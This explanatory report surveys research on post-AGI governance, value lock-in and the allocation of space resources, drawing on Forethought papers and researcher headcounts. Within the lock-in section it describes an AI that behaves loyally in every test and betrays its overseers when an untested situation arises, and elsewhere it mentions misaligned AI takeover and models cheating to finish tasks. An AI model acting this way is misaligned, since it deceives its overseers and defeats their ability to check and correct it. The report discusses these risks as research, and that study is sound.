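# Post-AGI governance, value lock-in and space resources: three research questions with few researchers

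## What are these three questions, and why are they grouped together?

Very few people research post-AGI governance, value lock-in or the allocation of space resources. All three subjects concern the same possible future, in which artificial intelligence matches or exceeds people at nearly all work and people still direct it. Post-AGI governance covers the laws, institutions and distribution of power in a society where AI does most of the work. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as a value or an institution, will very probably last for a very long time. Researchers ask whether early choices about AI could cause lock-in. Space resources are the matter, energy, orbits and sites beyond Earth, from lunar ice to other galaxies, and nobody has settled who would get them.

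Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines it more precisely as AI that performs above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher formerly at Oxford, and Fin Moorhouse work at Forethought, a research organisation whose agenda the paper sets out.

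An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research. Systems that can do an AI researcher's job find better algorithms, which lead to more capable systems that find further improvements. This loop continues only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, many times in a row. Based on past efficiency gains in several kinds of software, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that the loop would accelerate.

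Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, and a sufficiently capable one might take control away from people to pursue them. Most people who worry about superintelligence have worried about this risk first.

### An example of each

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, such as breaking up a lawful protest, and those people can stall, refuse or change sides. A ruler whose police are drones and robots designed for total loyalty no longer needs those people. A court can still declare an order illegal, but if the machines also enforce the court's judgments, it is hard to say who could stop the ruler. This governance problem arises even if every machine works exactly as designed.

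Suppose the same government trains its official doctrine into the AI systems that advise ministers and teach children. Human supporters waver, and their children disagree with them. Religions and political institutions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI would let a regime store and copy its supporters in much the same way. The doctrine might then outlast every later objection, even the good ones.

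For space, the small version is whether a company that lands mining machines on an asteroid may keep what it digs up and keep others away. The large version concerns other stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 10 billion reachable galaxies, with around 100 billion stars in each. They calculate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes, one per galaxy, to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. No agreed procedure exists for deciding who may send such probes.

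### What alignment leaves open

Solving alignment would not answer any of these questions. Even if an AI obeys perfectly, somebody has to decide whom it should obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed both to uphold the US Constitution and to follow the President's orders. If the President orders something that may be unconstitutional, how sure must the AI be that it is before refusing? Better training techniques will not answer this, so somebody has to write the answer into the model specification, the developer's written statement of how its AI should behave.

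In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that whoever builds a superintelligence has to align it, and so has to decide its chain of command or the constitution it follows. The obvious default is for the project's governing board to have the last word, including on changes to that constitution. If superintelligent labour then grows to more than 99% of the economy, the board would have something close to the powers of a world government. It would also decide whether to hand power back to voters or to other countries.

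Alignment can mean more than obedience, and an AI aligned with good values might refuse the tyrant and share out the asteroids fairly. MacAskill wants work on this kind of "value-alignment", alongside work on keeping AI correctable. But somebody has to choose the values, and he expects companies to prefer models that stick with the status quo and make predictable moral judgments. Nobody has a finished picture of a good society to give an AI either. Asked what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had "no clue". People also couldn't leave every choice to an aligned superintelligence, because some of the choices come before any such system exists.

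### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is mainly about the timing. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century's worth of technical progress in about ten years, based on how fast research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025 they estimated that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grew about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives an effective AI workforce that grows about 25-fold a year. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI contributes as much as people do, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

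It is harder to estimate how much progress this would produce, because research has diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for both effects in a simple growth model and calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the ten years, or roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, which assumes no feedback loop and no further growth in the computing power used for training, effort still grows ten million-fold.

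The argument is weakest where research depends on the physical world, because drug trials are hard to speed up and laboratories cost money. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to about 10,000-fold, a figure they assume rather than derive. They also point out that fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could keep the average high even if medicine made no progress. That is true of the average, but a century of progress in mathematics would be much easier for governments to handle than a century of progress in robotics. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

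The three questions depend on technology speeding up while people do not, whatever the exact figure. If history were replayed at ten times the speed, the Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Elections and treaty conferences would still run at roughly their old pace. A slower explosion would give institutions more time, but they would have to react to the same things.

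MacAskill and Moorhouse use the name "grand challenges" for developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. They list ten headings:

- AI takeover, in which misaligned systems disempower people
- highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and far larger nuclear arsenals
- power-concentrating mechanisms, among them loyal automated armies, AI-assisted coups and the flow of income to owners of capital
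- value lock-in mechanisms, including mass surveillance, AI with permanent values, unbreakable commitments and a world government without rivals
- AI agents and digital minds, meaning legal liability for what AI agents do and the rights of AI systems that may be conscious
- space governance
- new competitive pressures, such as races to cut corners on safety
- epistemic disruption, from mass persuasion on the bad side to better forecasting on the good
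- abundance, and whether people share it
- unknown unknowns

MacAskill's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* (August 2025) lists six priorities beyond preventing AI takeover and engineered pandemics. He puts preventing post-AGI autocracy first, because human labour would lose its value and one person could in principle command the whole military and economy. The second is governing projects to build superintelligence, since such a project would have the power to shape the world. The others are deep space governance, the character AI systems should have, a regime of AI rights, and AI tools for reasoning, coordination and decision-making. He offers the specific proposals as proof of concept, and in the longer essay behind the list he expects many of them to turn out misguided or even harmful.

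On the list, autocracy and the control of superintelligence projects belong to post-AGI governance, space has its own entry, and lock-in has none. Lock-in is instead the reason the whole list is urgent, because a bad law on AI rights or asteroid claims matters far more if nobody can later repeal it. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) comes closest to grouping the three questions as this report does. It treats values, institutions and the distribution of resources together as things that this century might lock in.

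### How the questions connect

Control of space resources can decide who holds power. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and a country or company that captured much of the rest would have a far larger industrial base than its rivals could build on Earth. It could come to dominate them without attacking them or even making them poorer in absolute terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the growth of Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. The modern state still draws power from that land, despite several political upheavals since.

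Power in turn determines which institutions last. Governments have usually faced foreign rivals, which limit how long a bad system can survive. A state or coalition stronger than the rest of the world combined would have no such rivals, so its constitution could last for an extremely long time. Institutions then determine how people share resources, including those in space. If international law clearly forbids anyone from seizing space resources for themselves, other countries are more likely to step in while they still can. If it does not, MacAskill thinks the likely outcome is "seizers keepers", in which whoever arrives first keeps the resources indefinitely.

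These links are also a practical reason to study the questions together, because a remedy for one danger can worsen another. For example, some people want a single project to build AGI so that competitors stop cutting corners on safety, but a single project would also give more power to fewer people.

The link from space to power is the weakest, as its proponents acknowledge. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, published by MacAskill and Moorhouse in March 2026, lists eight projects in rough order of enthusiasm and places a space governance institute seventh. They are much less confident about it than about the other projects, because space might become relevant only late in an intelligence explosion. By then somebody may already dominate on Earth, in which case power would determine who gets the asteroids, rather than the reverse. In February 2026 MacAskill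 asked attendees at a specialist meeting to rank nine areas by priority. Post-AGI governance tied for third and space governance came last. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned of selection bias, so the ranking is weak evidence of what people outside the meeting think.

### The objection that alignment must come first

All of this assumes that people stay in charge. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), an outside account of these debates, describes the rival view, that misaligned superintelligence is a danger that "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". Greg Colbourn, who wants a global moratorium on superintelligence, argued for this view in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum a week after the paper came out. Colbourn wrote that nobody has shown that aligning or controlling a superintelligence is possible even in principle, that takeover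 is the default outcome, and that the other challenges "don't materialise" unless humans keep control.

Moorhouse agreed that anyone who thinks takeover overwhelmingly likely should concentrate on preventing it. For everyone else, he compared a person who puts the chance of takeover at 60% with one who puts it at 1%, assuming that extra work is equally tractable and equally neglected on both sides. Work against takeover is then 60 times as important to the first person as to the second. Other work matters if there is no takeover, which the first person thinks is 40% likely and the second 99%, so it is still about 0.4 times as important to the first person as to the second. Colbourn, whose own estimate of the chance of takeover was about 90%, redid the calculation and got 0.1.

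Even at 90%, the other questions keep some of their value. If the two fields were equally crowded, an hour spent on preventing takeover would be worth nine spent on the rest, but AI safety is more crowded. In May 2026 MacAskill guessed that the effective altruism and AI safety communities were giving it ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as they gave to work on the risk of people using AI to concentrate power. That gap could cancel a ninefold difference in importance, but this depends on how quickly returns fall as a field gets more crowded, which nobody has measured for these fields.

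The odds of extinction may have changed. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports that people who care most about the very long run have shifted their attention towards extreme concentration of power. Hutchinson attributes this partly to alignment looking more promising than it did a decade ago. Models can work out what a person wants from a short, vague request, and when they go wrong, their aims are often easy to understand, as when they cheat to finish a task. Hutchinson also suspects that some of the shift is fashion.

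Colbourn also argued, in a point the calculation does not address, that if the only way to avoid takeover is not to build superintelligence, then work that presupposes a safe one is redundant. That follows if alignment is impossible, but much less clearly if it is only hard. Colbourn accepted that the other issues become relevant once there is consensus on a solution, or once the world collectively decides to take the remaining risk. The governance question, at least, arises before superintelligence is built. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people could use systems of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company, and that this danger would come before the danger of AI takeover, because a takeover is easier when the AI is helping humans who already hold some power.

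## Who works on these questions, and how few are they?

Perhaps a few dozen people study these three questions on the assumption that AI will eventually do most work, and many of them do it part-time. Far more people study constitutions, the persistence of institutions or space law without that assumption. With them included, the total is several hundred for space and probably thousands for each of the other two questions.

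Which count to use depends on its purpose. A lawyer who drafts mining licences may know a lot about property on the Moon but never have asked what happens to it if robots can double the number of mining machines every few months. Almost nobody is working on that question, so the small count is the right one for a researcher choosing a subject. But the lawyers and diplomats in the larger group have most of the relevant expertise and will draft the rules.

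### Space: hundreds of people, or three

The best figures are for space. Jordan Stone, who works on space governance and how it relates to AI, discussed the size of the field in an Effective Altruism Forum comment that was online by December 2025. He said that lists of everyone working on space governance from a longtermist perspective, meaning with the very long-run future mainly in mind, tend to have 10 to 15 names. He estimated that their combined work on the subject equals that of about three full-time employees, which averages out to between a day and a day and a half a week per person.

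Stone was about 90% sure he knew of everyone in the field. That is plausible for a field this small, especially because most newcomers contact the same person, Fin Moorhouse. But Stone does not share the names publicly without permission, so outsiders can't check who is on the lists or how he added up their hours.

In *Space governance*, an 80,000 Hours profile of the field, Moorhouse gave a lower estimate of fewer than five people researching the subject from a longtermist perspective, with a combined effort of maybe one full-time equivalent. Part of the gap is probably because Moorhouse counted researchers and Stone counted everybody working on the problem. The estimates may also have been made at different times. The profile has satellite figures from mid-2025, but its headcount could be several years old, since a footnote still describes Moorhouse as working at Oxford's Future of Humanity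 Institute, an earlier job.

Moorhouse also estimated that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance of any kind, including academic research, strategic planning in companies, and national and international policy. He does not say how he reached this number. It looks low, given how many countries now have space laws or have signed agreements on exploration, and is best read as a rough minimum.

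By headcount, the wider field is roughly 30 to 100 times the size of the longtermist one. Dividing the wider field's 400 to 500 people by the longtermist field's one to three full-time equivalents gives a ratio of about 130 to 500, but this exaggerates the gap because some of the 400 to 500 surely work part-time too.

Think tanks such as the Secure World Foundation and the European Space Policy Institute work on legal and military questions in orbit, McGill University has an institute of air and space law, and a United Nations committee has a working group on space resources. Hardly any of this work concerns who should own other star systems, which explains why Stone describes a field of three while 80,000 Hours judges many aspects of space governance "significantly less neglected" than the other problems it prioritises. 80,000 Hours still considers the field as a whole more neglected than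 most issues people work on.

The two small estimates are also less independent than they look. Moorhouse wrote one, and the other comes from Stone, who has since written a paper with him. People in a small field also have some reason to describe it as neglected, because that helps attract recruits and money.

### Lock-in: a ranking without a headcount

Nobody seems to have published a comparable headcount for lock-in. The organisation most directly devoted to it is Formation Research, a nonprofit that Alfie Lamerton has been setting up to study what he calls lock-in risk. It is very small, and Lamerton has advertised for a cofounder, a machine learning researcher and a security researcher.

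Lamerton has ranked the routes to a bad lock-in by how neglected they are. He considers takeover by misaligned AI the least neglected, because much of the AI safety field already works on it. He places war between great powers somewhere in the middle, since many people study it but fewer study what AI would change. He considers AI-enabled coups highly neglected, along with gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to rely on AI instead of people. He ranks the growing involvement of AI companies in politics among the most neglected, and found plenty of documentation of it but very little work on remedies.

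Lamerton measures how neglected a subject is within the AI safety community, relative to its importance, so a subject can rank as neglected even if thousands of people work on it elsewhere. He notes, for example, that social scientists have studied democratic backsliding extensively, but that AI's possible role in it is still underexplored. He also calls his categories "somewhat arbitrary" and his treatment of many areas shallow. The choice of categories affects the ranking, because dividing a subject more finely leaves fewer people in each part.

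The larger group for lock-in includes historians and political scientists who study why some institutions last, and sociologists and economists who study path dependence, meaning how later outcomes depend on early events that could have gone differently. These are ordinary academic subjects, so the group probably numbers in the thousands, though that is a guess.

### Post-AGI governance: a few groups and some professors

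Forethought publishes the most on governance. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar write there about coups and world government, and MacAskill writes about international projects to build AGI. Stefan Torges writes about how governments should use AI and how one person might come to control it.

The Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague studies how societies change when AI systems replace people inside them. Jan Kulveit, who works there, and several co-authors introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit best known for its scenario AI 2027, approaches governance by asking who would control the first superintelligence.

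A few academics work on the subject at universities. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, discussed "Liberalism Forever" on Forethought's podcast in July 2026. Philip Trammell, an economist, has written for Forethought on whether workers could keep a large share of income after automation. All three also have pages on Forethought's website, so adding up the groups' lists would count some people twice.

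Constitutional law, taught at nearly every law school, and political science, taught at most universities, are much larger fields. Their scholars have long studied how to divide power and restrain rulers, but they have usually assumed that a government needs human soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

### What one organisation has published

Forethought's publications offer a firmer count, because anyone can repeat it. In December 2026 Forethought's *Our research* listed 83 pieces. Sorting them by title gives the following:

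| Question | Pieces | Authors | What the titles cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-AGI governance | 14 | at least 5 | international AGI projects, coups, government use of AI |
| Lock-in | 4 | at least 5 | AGI and lock-in, path dependence, binding agreements, the persistence of early AI behaviour |
| Space resources | 4 | 5 | launch denial, orbital data centres, lock-out, surveillance of interstellar probes |

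That makes 22 pieces, or about a quarter of the total, by at least 13 people. MacAskill and Lukas Finnveden each wrote on both governance and lock-in. Most of the other 61 pieces are about how fast AI will progress, how AI systems should behave, tools for better reasoning, and ethics.

The governance total is the most inclusive. Eight of the 14 pieces are about an international project to build AGI, or existing bodies such as Intelsat and the United Nations that such a project might copy. Others are about how somebody could seize power. Only two or three mainly address the constitutional question itself, which is how a state or a world government should work once AI is doing most of the work.

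The other rows also amount to less than they first appear to. The piece on orbital data centres is mostly about engineering and cost, and is only indirectly relevant to who gets the resources of space. *AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, began as a project at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, before Forethought existed in its present form.

Sorting by title can also undercount. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses all three questions but appears in none of the rows. The number of publications also doesn't measure how much time people spent, since a long report and a short essay each count once.

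Forethought's careers page describes its work to date as modelling AI progress, mapping the challenges that follow, understanding coups, and making the case for improving the future as well as preserving it. The page lists the governance of deep space resources under "other topics we are interested in", which fits the low numbers for space.

The staff list shows less clearly than the publications who works on these questions. In November 2026 Forethought's *About us* page listed 14 people on the main team, nine of them with research titles. Those nine also work on subjects far from these three questions, such as the data that AI training needs. Torges does not have a research title (he is Head of Strategic Initiatives), but Forethought's newsletter carried three essays by him in October and November, on military command, extreme power concentration and how long humanity should reflect before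 settling its values.

### How easily a field this small can change

Avi Parrack co-wrote two of the four space pieces. In the summer of 2026, Forethought introduced him as one of its researchers and a physics PhD student at Stanford. His paper with Stone and Moorhouse on whether a first mover could lock everyone else out of space came out on 30 October. On 10 November, Forethought wrote in its newsletter, *ForeWord*, that he "was a researcher at Forethought".

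Parrack may well continue the work elsewhere, and he was still discussing it on Forethought's podcast that day. But if the field has only three full-time equivalents, it loses a third of them when one full-time researcher changes subject. Of the five people who wrote the space pieces, only Mia Taylor was on Forethought's main team list in November 2026. Moorhouse was not, although Forethought also has affiliates and fellows outside the main team. Forethought describes Stone as a visiting scholar.

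The field can grow just as abruptly. Stone and Chase Hamilton are spinning a space governance organisation out of Forethought, and were looking for people to join them. Someone at an AI governance organisation replied to Stone's announcement, hoping the new group would lead thinking on space as Forethought has on AI. Two full-time recruits would raise Stone's estimate from three to five. Stone's own move would add little, since he had presumably counted himself already.

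Space governance was briefly fashionable among effective altruists, who founded the Space Futures Initiative and the Center for Space Governance, according to *Space Governance is not a cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, funded some of this work, including the Space Futures Initiative. After FTX went bankrupt in 2022, many of the people involved moved to AI safety or other subjects.

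When Forethought launched in March 2025, its four cofounders reported that two wealthy individuals had given it enough money to last until about March 2026. The cofounders said they were seeking another $1–2 million, partly to diversify their funding, and intended to stay small and grow slowly. Forethought has since outlasted that first funding and grown to 14 staff, and it is still funded by donations from private individuals. Its output on space has also grown, with all four pieces published between December 2025 and October 2026.

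## Could advanced AI make values or institutions permanent?

Advanced AI could probably make values or institutions last for millions of years, if the people in charge of it wanted that and had no serious rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the main case for this in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that AGI would let an institution record a detailed set of values without loss, pursue them competently and stop anyone from interfering, for at least millions and plausibly trillions of years.

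They claim only that this would be technically feasible. They spend about three of 40 pages on whether anybody would do it, and less than one on whether it would be good. They don't assume superintelligence. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and they accept that the stabilising technology might take longer to develop than AGI.

### Competing definitions

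In *Value lock-in notes*, Riedel (2021) based his definition of lock-in on the "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If that agency is an AGI whose values never change, its values are locked in. The lock-in is global if it covers all life that originated on Earth.

*AGI and Lock-In* does not require a single agency in its definition, only that some feature of the world will very probably last for a very long time. Values are locked in when a civilisation has narrowed the range of values it might end up with, and any powerful actor is very unlikely to adopt values outside that range. Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends, but Finnveden and colleagues also count cases that last for millions of years and greatly affect how good the long-run future is.

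These definitions lead to different answers if, say, ten states each have an unchanging ideology and defences that the others cannot break. Nobody rules that whole world, so it doesn't meet Riedel's earlier definition. It does meet the later one, because anyone could predict its main features a million years ahead.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord described lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. If a government fills the world with AI systems that could amend its constitution but never want to, it is unclear whether the constitution is impossible to change. Their own definition depends only on the probability of change. They admit this has a drawback, because it treats a rash decision to freeze somebody's current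 opinions the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to new arguments.

Later writers have mostly kept the idea of long-lasting stability. Formation Research, the small nonprofit that studies lock-in risk, has tried to make it measurable by calling a feature locked in if it stays the same, within some margin, from one date to a much later one. By that standard the pyramids of Giza have been locked in for about 4,500 years, so Formation Research needs further criteria, such as harm and oppression, to identify the worrying cases. Historians can check whether something meets this definition, whereas nobody can check a probability about the next million years soon enough for the answer to be useful.

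### What ended past regimes

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove most of the things that ended past regimes. If so, the fact that no regime has lasted anything like a million years is weaker evidence that none will.

Foreign powers ended many past regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreign prosperity can also weaken a regime. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because there would be no other countries. No world government has existed, but Finnveden and colleagues consider this weak evidence that none ever will, because one has only recently become technically possible.

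Rulers also die, and their successors have their own ideas. Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first. Longer lives for human rulers might therefore change less than expected. An AI system that held power would not age, and copies in many places would make it very hard to assassinate.

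New technology can change what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups and made hierarchy more acceptable, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Such changes would end once people had invented every major technology. They might stop mattering much earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it. But printing also changed the minds of people who already held power, so such a lead seems to protect existing values only if the people in power, or the AI systems that act for them, no longer change their minds.

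Finally, coups and revolutions succeed when soldiers and police join them or stand aside, and loyal machines would do neither. Without such support, an uprising would face overwhelming force. Apart from the point about foreigners, all these replies depend on AI systems staying loyal indefinitely.

### Storing values for a billion years

People have mostly preserved their values in writing, which leaves a lot out. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a technology they never saw. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind instead. This might be a simulation of a particular human brain, or an AI system that had talked with the founders at length about how their rules apply to difficult cases. Either would be a digital file, so computers could copy it exactly and repair it.

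The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the repair works. Suppose a computer keeps 21 copies of every bit (a single 0 or 1) and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping on any given day. Once a day the computer resets all 21 copies to whatever the majority shows. It loses the correct value only if at least 11 copies flip on the same day. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 copies out of 21, so the chance of this is about

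352,716 × 0.001¹¹ × 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸ per day.

A billion years contains about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so a record of 10¹² bits, or about 125 gigabytes, has 3.65 × 10²³ opportunities for a bit to fail. Multiplying that number by the chance that a given bit fails on a given day, with 21 copies, gives a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 that the record suffers any damage in a billion years. Keeping 23 copies instead would reduce the risk about 260-fold. Finnveden and colleagues consider storage one of the solid parts of their case because the storage needed rises in proportion to the number of copies, while the risk falls exponentially.

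Real memory is much more reliable than in this example. The economist Philip Trammell asked for an estimate in the forum comments on *AGI and Lock-In*, and Finnveden used a figure for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 flips per hundred billion bits per day. At that rate, a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) stored with five copies of each bit would have a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years undamaged, while three copies would leave a million or more errors. To guard against earthquakes and careless staff, Finnveden added four more sites, with somebody replacing any lost copy within a day, which brought the total to 25 times the original storage. Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that devoted 96% of its storage to backups would fall behind its competitors. Finnveden replied that it would need to protect only a few crucial files this way, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

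All these results depend on the copies failing independently. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance each day that a faulty software update corrupts all the copies at once. Over a billion years this would happen about 365 times, and having a thousand copies instead of 21 would not help. To keep the risk to 1 in 10,000 over the whole period, such an update would have to occur less than once every ten trillion years on average.

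Spreading the copies out helps less than one might expect. If three data centres each hold seven of the 21 copies, and each centre has a one in a million chance per day of silently corrupting everything it holds, two centres would fail on the same day about once every 900 million years. Those two centres would have a majority, 14 of the 21 votes.

Finnveden and colleagues assume independence only for small hardware faults. They expect larger accidents to be rare and usually noticeable, so the institution can restore the damaged site from the others. That is reasonable for earthquakes and meteors, but much less so for a mistake that every site accepts as correct.

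### Getting the values into an AI

An institution must also first give its AI the right values. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires only a relatively easy version of alignment. The AI can be about as capable as a human. It can also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban competing systems and study its own for as long as it liked. The institution could also tolerate small errors. For example, an AI that enforces a weapons ban doesn't need to judge every borderline case as its makers would, as long as it stops flagrant violations.

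To check that its AI systems had adopted the values, the institution would test them in simulated situations, especially crises in which disloyalty would do the most damage. But some situations are too long or too expensive to simulate. A disloyal system that could recognise one of these might behave loyally in every test and betray the institution only when such a situation actually occurred.

Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising a system closely whenever it encounters a situation that no test has covered, and also examining its internal computations. They are unsure how readable those computations will be, but they think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually make AGI highly transparent.

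Lock-in could happen even if alignment fails. Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems would then end up in control, and those systems could have stable goals too.

### Keeping goals fixed while the AI learns

Exact copying protects a stored mind, but an AI that runs a government has to learn about the world, and learning changes the AI. How much this matters depends on how the AI holds its goals. If they are separate from everything else it knows, for example in a utility function (a formula that scores possible outcomes), the institution could protect the formula and let the rest of the system learn freely. Human values seem instead to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, any of which a new experience can alter. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden said that he had mostly imagined AGI with values mixed up in this way.

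Even a separate formula would have to refer to things in the world, such as people or votes. If the AI's concept of a person changes, its goal may change even if nobody edits the formula.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, that living forever does not keep anyone's values stable. He points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely but often change their values, and that software never dies but "consistently rots". He also sees good reasons to doubt that AGI would keep its values in a separate, protected part.

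The review came out before *AGI and Lock-In*, which cites it but does not answer it point by point. Still, Finnveden and colleagues don't rely on immortality alone, or on separate goals. They propose resetting AI systems often to a tested state, running several copies on the same task, and having less experienced copies supervise the ones that have learned most. For instance, an AI researcher that had spent years on a problem would need approval for every new design from copies that had spent much less time on it. Hanson's comparison with firms is not very strong, because no firm can restore its founding staff from a backup. Software rot is a better comparison, because an old program usually fails when the systems around it have changed, and resetting it to its original state would not help.

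Resets and supervision also have drawbacks. Resetting a system destroys what it has learned, and a supervisor that knows much less than the system may not understand what it is approving. Finnveden and colleagues still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They are less certain of this than of the rest of their argument, because they cannot identify and rule out every way values might drift.

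### Old instructions in a new world

Suppose the founders order their AI to preserve democracy, and 10,000 years later most citizens are digital minds that can copy themselves in seconds. If the founders never considered whether every copy should get a vote, even a perfect record of their instructions doesn't contain the answer.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking up the stored mind and asking it to judge. It would have had no chance to drift, but it would know nothing about the intervening 10,000 years, and its verdict could depend on how it was briefed. To address this, they suggest waking many copies, giving them the facts and arguments in different orders, and letting them debate. If the copies still disagree, the institution would know that the verdict depends on the briefing. It could then choose an option that is safe but not ideal, and keep its systems away from the question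 in future.

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and philosophy, raised a harder case in the comments on *AGI and Lock-In*. He imagined a civilisation locked in to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much. The argument is wrong, but it convinces most of the civilisation's AI systems because it exploits a widespread flaw in their reasoning. They then fill the universe with something worthless while believing that they are faithful to their original values. This is another case of the faulty update, and a majority vote among the copies would not prevent it if they all share the flaw.

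Finnveden broadly agreed that this would remain an open problem for any civilisation that wanted to keep thinking about its values, though his best guess was that a competent and open-minded one would get the answers right. He said other civilisations could be "unreasonably conservative", giving most AI systems narrow jobs, letting a few work on engineering, and allowing none to do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though this seemed to him a bad idea. Dai doubted that engineering could be kept separate from philosophy, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often involves philosophical questions.

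Dai also questioned whether feasibility is the right question. If the only workable method of lock-in wastes 99% of what the universe could have been worth, the waste matters more than the fact that the method works. He had a point, because the case for feasibility is much stronger for some kinds of society than for others. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up economic growth and new technology altogether and so would rarely face a question its founders had not foreseen. A dictator who cares only about staying in power might accept such a society, but one that keeps learning and exploring while staying true to its founders' intentions is much harder to lock in.

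### Rebels, rivals and aliens

For the last step, Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and ask what could remove it.

Natural disasters probably could not end an institution run by AI systems. Ord put the chance that one permanently ruins humanity at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or roughly one such disaster in a million years. But asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills plants, and AI systems with nuclear power or enough stored energy could do without sunlight.

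Rebels would face surveillance. In the extreme version, one loyal AI watches every person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that renting at least roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, or around seven times the world's output. But they note that the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the bill would drop below $20 trillion in two decades, and AGI would probably make the world far richer. A dominant institution could also watch for much less, perhaps only attempts to build very destructive weapons or to leave for space without permission. The main uncertainty they mention is hacking, since one attack might do more damage in a highly centralised world.

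Other powerful states are a more serious difficulty, because the assumption of dominance leaves them out. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky considered lock-in one of the less developed parts of his blog series, which had argued that this century could be the most important in history. He thought technology could remove most sources of change, such as ageing, generational turnover and the limits of government control, but not competition between societies, because advanced societies could still attack or threaten one another.

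Karnofsky described three ways in which this competition might nevertheless end. A lead of a few months in developing advanced AI might be worth several centuries of technical progress, enough for one power to take over. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and commit not to attack one another. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. If none of these happened, competition could continue forever and still have a predictable result: the most ambitious and aggressive beings would occupy most of the galaxy.

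Hanson distinguishes that kind of convergence from a takeover, and accuses MacAskill of confusing the two. He doubts that any one AI project will get far enough ahead of the others to rule the world. He is more worried that people will deliberately set up central authorities to regulate competition between values, and that such an authority could itself stop those values from changing.

A co-author, apparently Finnveden, conceded in a reply to a comment on *AGI and Lock-In* that rivalry among several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. He still saw a "non-trivial probability" that one institution would dominate, or that rivals would agree on a stable compromise or settle into a lasting stand-off. He gave little argument for this beyond saying that these outcomes sounded plausible and that he had heard no great arguments for being confident in anything else. These reasons justify taking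 the possibility seriously, but they don't support any particular probability.

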